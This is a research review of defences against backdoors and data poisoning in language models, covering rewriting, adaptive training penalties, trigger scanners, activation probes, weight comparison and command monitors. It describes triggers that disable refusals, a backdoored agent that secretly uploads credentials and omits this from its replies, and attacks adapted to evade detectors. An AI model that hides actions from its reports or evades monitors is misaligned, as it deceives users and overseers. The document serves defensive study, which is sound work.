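
A filter scores each example, for instance on harmful content or unnatural wording, and removes those that score badly. This can catch openly harmful examples, but a backdoor may exist only as a pattern across the dataset. If Michael always gets answers in German and nobody else does, each answer is harmless on its own, but together they form a backdoor. Testing the suspicious examples as a group can also mislead, since Clarke and colleagues found poisoned sets that had no effect until clean data was added.

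A developer could instead search the whole dataset for words in prompts that predict something unusual in the responses. But with 50,000 words and 100 features of a response, there are 5 million pairs to test, and a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 5,000 of them by chance.

Rewriting every training example avoids the need to identify the poisoned ones. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, search a collection of benign prompts for those most similar to each training example, then give the example and those prompts to a language model with instructions to write a safe version. They call this open-book rewriting. Closed-book rewriting leaves out the benign prompts.

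They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on data poisoned with five kinds of backdoor. The table gives average attack success rates. It also shows how long rewriting, training and testing took for one attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Open-book rewriting | Rewrites the data using benign prompts as a guide | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
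| Closed-book rewriting | Rewrites the data from instructions alone | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes its answer | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| CROW | Penalises inconsistency between the model's layers during training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| Quantisation | Stores the finished model less precisely | 71.5% | 4.7 minutes |

Open-book rewriting lowered the attack success rate by 18 percentage points, or 37%, compared with CleanGen, the best earlier defence. The 51% improvement reported in the abstract is also a relative reduction, but it is averaged over several earlier methods that hardly worked. CleanGen did slightly better on one of the four models, but it slows down every answer. It raised the time for generating the test answers from 0.3 minutes to 29.3, whereas rewriting took 1.1 minutes and was done only once.

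Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt put 100 harmful examples in a training set of 5,000, and the four models' average rate of harmful compliance rose from 13% to 69%. With open-book rewriting, it rose only to 31%. When they rewrote an ordinary dataset the same way, no model's average score on seven general benchmarks fell.

If the reference collection is clean, open-book rewriting is provably more likely than closed-book rewriting to produce a benign example, but the proof doesn't establish how much more likely. The experiments tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. A rewriter instructed to remove harm may not change examples that plant a preference for one brand.

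### The training run

A developer who can't be sure of the data can limit how far training moves the model, for example by adding a penalty for drifting from the original, like the KL term in RLHF. A fixed penalty requires a compromise, because a weak one lets harmful data change the model and a strong one prevents the model from learning the new task.

Goel and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty for each batch. Their loss is

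$$L = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $s_t$ is a risk score between 0 and 1. The score comes either from a small classifier that reads the original model's activations before it answers, or from another language model that judges the answers. If $\beta_{\min}$ were 0.1 and $\beta_{\max}$ 0.9, a batch with no apparent risk would give the data nine times the weight of the penalty, and a batch with the maximum risk would reverse the proportions.

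Harmful fine-tuning raised five models' attack success rates to 96% or more. With the adaptive penalty, the same fine-tuning left rates between 2% and 9%, close to where the models had started. A fixed constraint did nearly as well on the two Llama models but worse on the two Qwen models, with rates of about 14%, compared with 6% and 9% for the adaptive penalty. Three other defences left rates of 59% to 89%.

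The classifier adds little computation, according to Goel and colleagues. As with DPO, the developer also has to keep a copy of the original model in memory, unless the new model is trained as an adapter. Because the risk score measures harmfulness, poison that looks harmless may not raise it. The defence also works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights would not.

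A simpler defence is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, so that training keeps reinforcing the refusals. A method called Lisa alternates between training on the user's data and training on safety data. Li and colleagues tested it with 200 harmful examples among 2,000, and the share of harmful outputs fell from about 89% to 79% in the three models for which they give full results.

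Safety examples are particularly weak against backdoors because they normally lack the trigger. Souly and colleagues, acting as the attacker, added refusals of untriggered requests to help the model distinguish them from triggered ones. BackdoorAlign gives the defender a trigger for refusals. The provider puts a secret string in front of the safety examples and later adds the same string to every user's prompt.

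For fine-tuning services, Li and colleagues show that screening the uploaded data is an incomplete defence.

### The finished weights

Someone who receives a finished model may not know whether it has a backdoor, let alone what triggers it. Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ sequences of just three tokens.

#### Searching for the trigger

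Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026, exploits language models' tendency to memorise training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, collects recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. It detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors, and the models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

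The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that such methods only need to run the model, not train it, but that triggers that change and triggers based on a general feature remain hard to detect.

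*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When the attacker adapted the training to evade the method, the method failed in all 16 cases, and the attack's success rate did not fall.

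#### Inspecting activations

A defender can also check a model's activations for signs that a trigger has taken effect. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 50%. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work by Yan and colleagues that found such detection brittle and heavily dependent on the poison rate.

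*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and much of the later part of the network. The model carried the trigger's signal in a direction unrelated to the one it normally uses for language, so a defender looking for early signs of French would have missed it.

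*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features could suppress it. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

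#### Sampling at high temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues tested two ways to check a finished model for their hidden upload of credentials. The one that needs less compute raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If one token is a million times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only a thousand times as likely at temperature 2, because doubling the temperature takes the square root of the ratio. Behaviour that the model almost never shows without the trigger then appears occasionally.

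When the poisoned models always chose the most probable token, they uploaded credentials on at most 0.6% of untriggered requests. At temperature 2, they did so on 2.1% to 4.1%. A model trained only on the clean conversations never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 150 samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one upload. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew which command to look for. They suggest that a general detector of dangerous commands could work without that knowledge, though they didn't test one for this purpose.

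Even this is unnecessary if the attacker uses too much poison. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, there was too little clean data to train the model to upload only when the trigger was present, so most of the installed backdoors also fired on ordinary requests. A tester who ran 30 ordinary requests would have a 96% chance of exposing a backdoor that fires on a tenth of them.

#### Comparing weights

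The more demanding test compares the suspect model's weights with those of the base model. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so Pallakonda and colleagues also trained a clean model for comparison. For each weight matrix, they computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the weights in the fine-tuned and base models. The poisoned model's largest value was 2.2 times the clean model's at 4 billion parameters and 1.5 times at 8 billion.

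Pallakonda and colleagues assign this test to sites that distribute models, which could afford to train the comparison model. But they trained theirs with the suspect model's recipe and data, minus the poisoned half. A site would have to rely on whatever the publisher disclosed about the recipe and data, and they did not measure how much a mismatch in either would affect the test.

### The model's outputs

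Ordinary benchmarks detect backdoors poorly because they measure average behaviour without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The poisoned models scored higher than the clean ones on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses too much.

An agent's own account of its work may not reveal the attack either. When choosing the most probable tokens, the poisoned models never mentioned the upload in their replies, while the base model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The poisoned models learned to leave it out because the replies in their poisoned examples were copied unchanged from clean conversations, though no part of the training rewarded the omission.

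But the agent has to issue a command to do any harm, and a monitor can check each command before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier with 66 million parameters to label commands as safe, suspect or critical. They then used a language model to check, from the conversation, whether the user's request justified each critical command. The table shows the results on about 10,000 commands.

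| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge let through two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged, so adding it made detection slightly worse. The 100% figures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because every malicious command was the same upload in a different conversation. The classifier had not seen that upload in training, which is encouraging, but other kinds of attack could be harder to recognise.

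If one command in 10,000 were malicious, a false-positive rate of 1.73% would mean the monitor blocks about 173 legitimate commands for each malicious one. Users who see that many false alarms may start approving everything. But the monitor is the only test that needs no access to the model, and it would also catch an agent that misbehaves because of an injected prompt.

Another method, BEAT, is meant to detect triggered inputs from a chatbot's answers. It attaches a harmful question to the user's input and measures how much the input changes the model's answers to that question, since a trigger that turns off refusals should change them greatly. Its developers reported that it caught every triggered input at a 5% false-positive rate. In Li and colleagues' tests on other models and backdoors, it caught between 0% and 2% of triggered inputs at the same false-positive rate.

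In one of those tests, BEAT caught only 1% of the triggered inputs despite an AUROC of 92.6%. This can happen if a few clean inputs score higher than the triggered ones. If 7 of 100 clean inputs score higher than every triggered input and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 93%, but any threshold low enough to catch a triggered input also flags those 7. A defender who can tolerate few false alarms therefore needs to know the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate.

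### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control what others do with them, so some researchers try to make the model itself resist harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two methods. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker during training. At each step it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original parameters to reduce that harm:

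$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the parameters after the simulated attack, and $L_{\text{safety}}$ is low if the attacked model still tends to refuse. Another term preserves the model's performance on ordinary text.

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful task and of ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. The aim is for each fine-tuning step towards harmful answers to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

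Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known attacks raised success rates against models protected by these methods from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. The protection also generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

### Defences against attacks from another stage

Researchers usually test a defence against the attack it was designed for. Li and colleagues also paired attacks with defences that act at a different stage, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

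| Attack | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A Shakespearean sentence turns off refusals | Antidote, which deletes parameters linked to harmful answers after training | Fell from 84% to 44% in one model; unchanged or higher in the other four |
| The same | Safe LoRA, which moves an adapter's weights towards those of a safety-trained model | Fell by 8 to 26 points in four models; stayed at 100% in the fifth |
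| A user merges a backdoored adapter with a harmless one | Safe LoRA | Fell by 4 points or less, from 90% to 96% |
| The trigger is in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers | Vaccine, BackdoorAlign or RepNoise, applied before the attack | 98% to 100% in every test |

The failures in the last two rows plausibly occur because the defence and the backdoor involve different parameters. Safe LoRA looks for the difference that safety training made, which Li and colleagues think is mainly in the attention matrices, but the merged adapter's backdoor is in the feed-forward matrices. The three defences in the last row protect the intermediate layers, but the attack targets the embedding layer.

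Antidote made one model much less safe. In the base version of Llama-3B, which has had no safety training, it raised the attack's success rate with the trigger from 64% to 98%, and compliance with harmful requests without the trigger from 4% to 88%.

A repair that works on one model can also work less well on a similar model, or even make it worse. Li and colleagues took models that had the Shakespearean backdoor and trained them on 50 refusals. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in the instruction-tuned Qwen-4B but rose from 82% to 88% in the instruction-tuned Llama-3B. BEEAR searches for a change to the model's internal activations that produces harmful answers, then trains the model to refuse even when that change is applied. It cut the success rate from 52% to 0% in the base Qwen-4B, but only from 88% to 55% in the base Llama-3B.

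Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the starting rates varied widely between experiments. Before any defence, the Shakespearean backdoor succeeded 56% of the time in the instruction-tuned Qwen-4B in one experiment, 4% in another and 8% in a third. For the base Llama-3B, the rates were 96%, 64% and 74%. Safe LoRA's 12-point reduction in that model amounts to six of the 50 test prompts. It is also smaller than the 32-point range of the starting rates. Chance can't explain the embedding-layer results, where the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time against all three defences in all three models.
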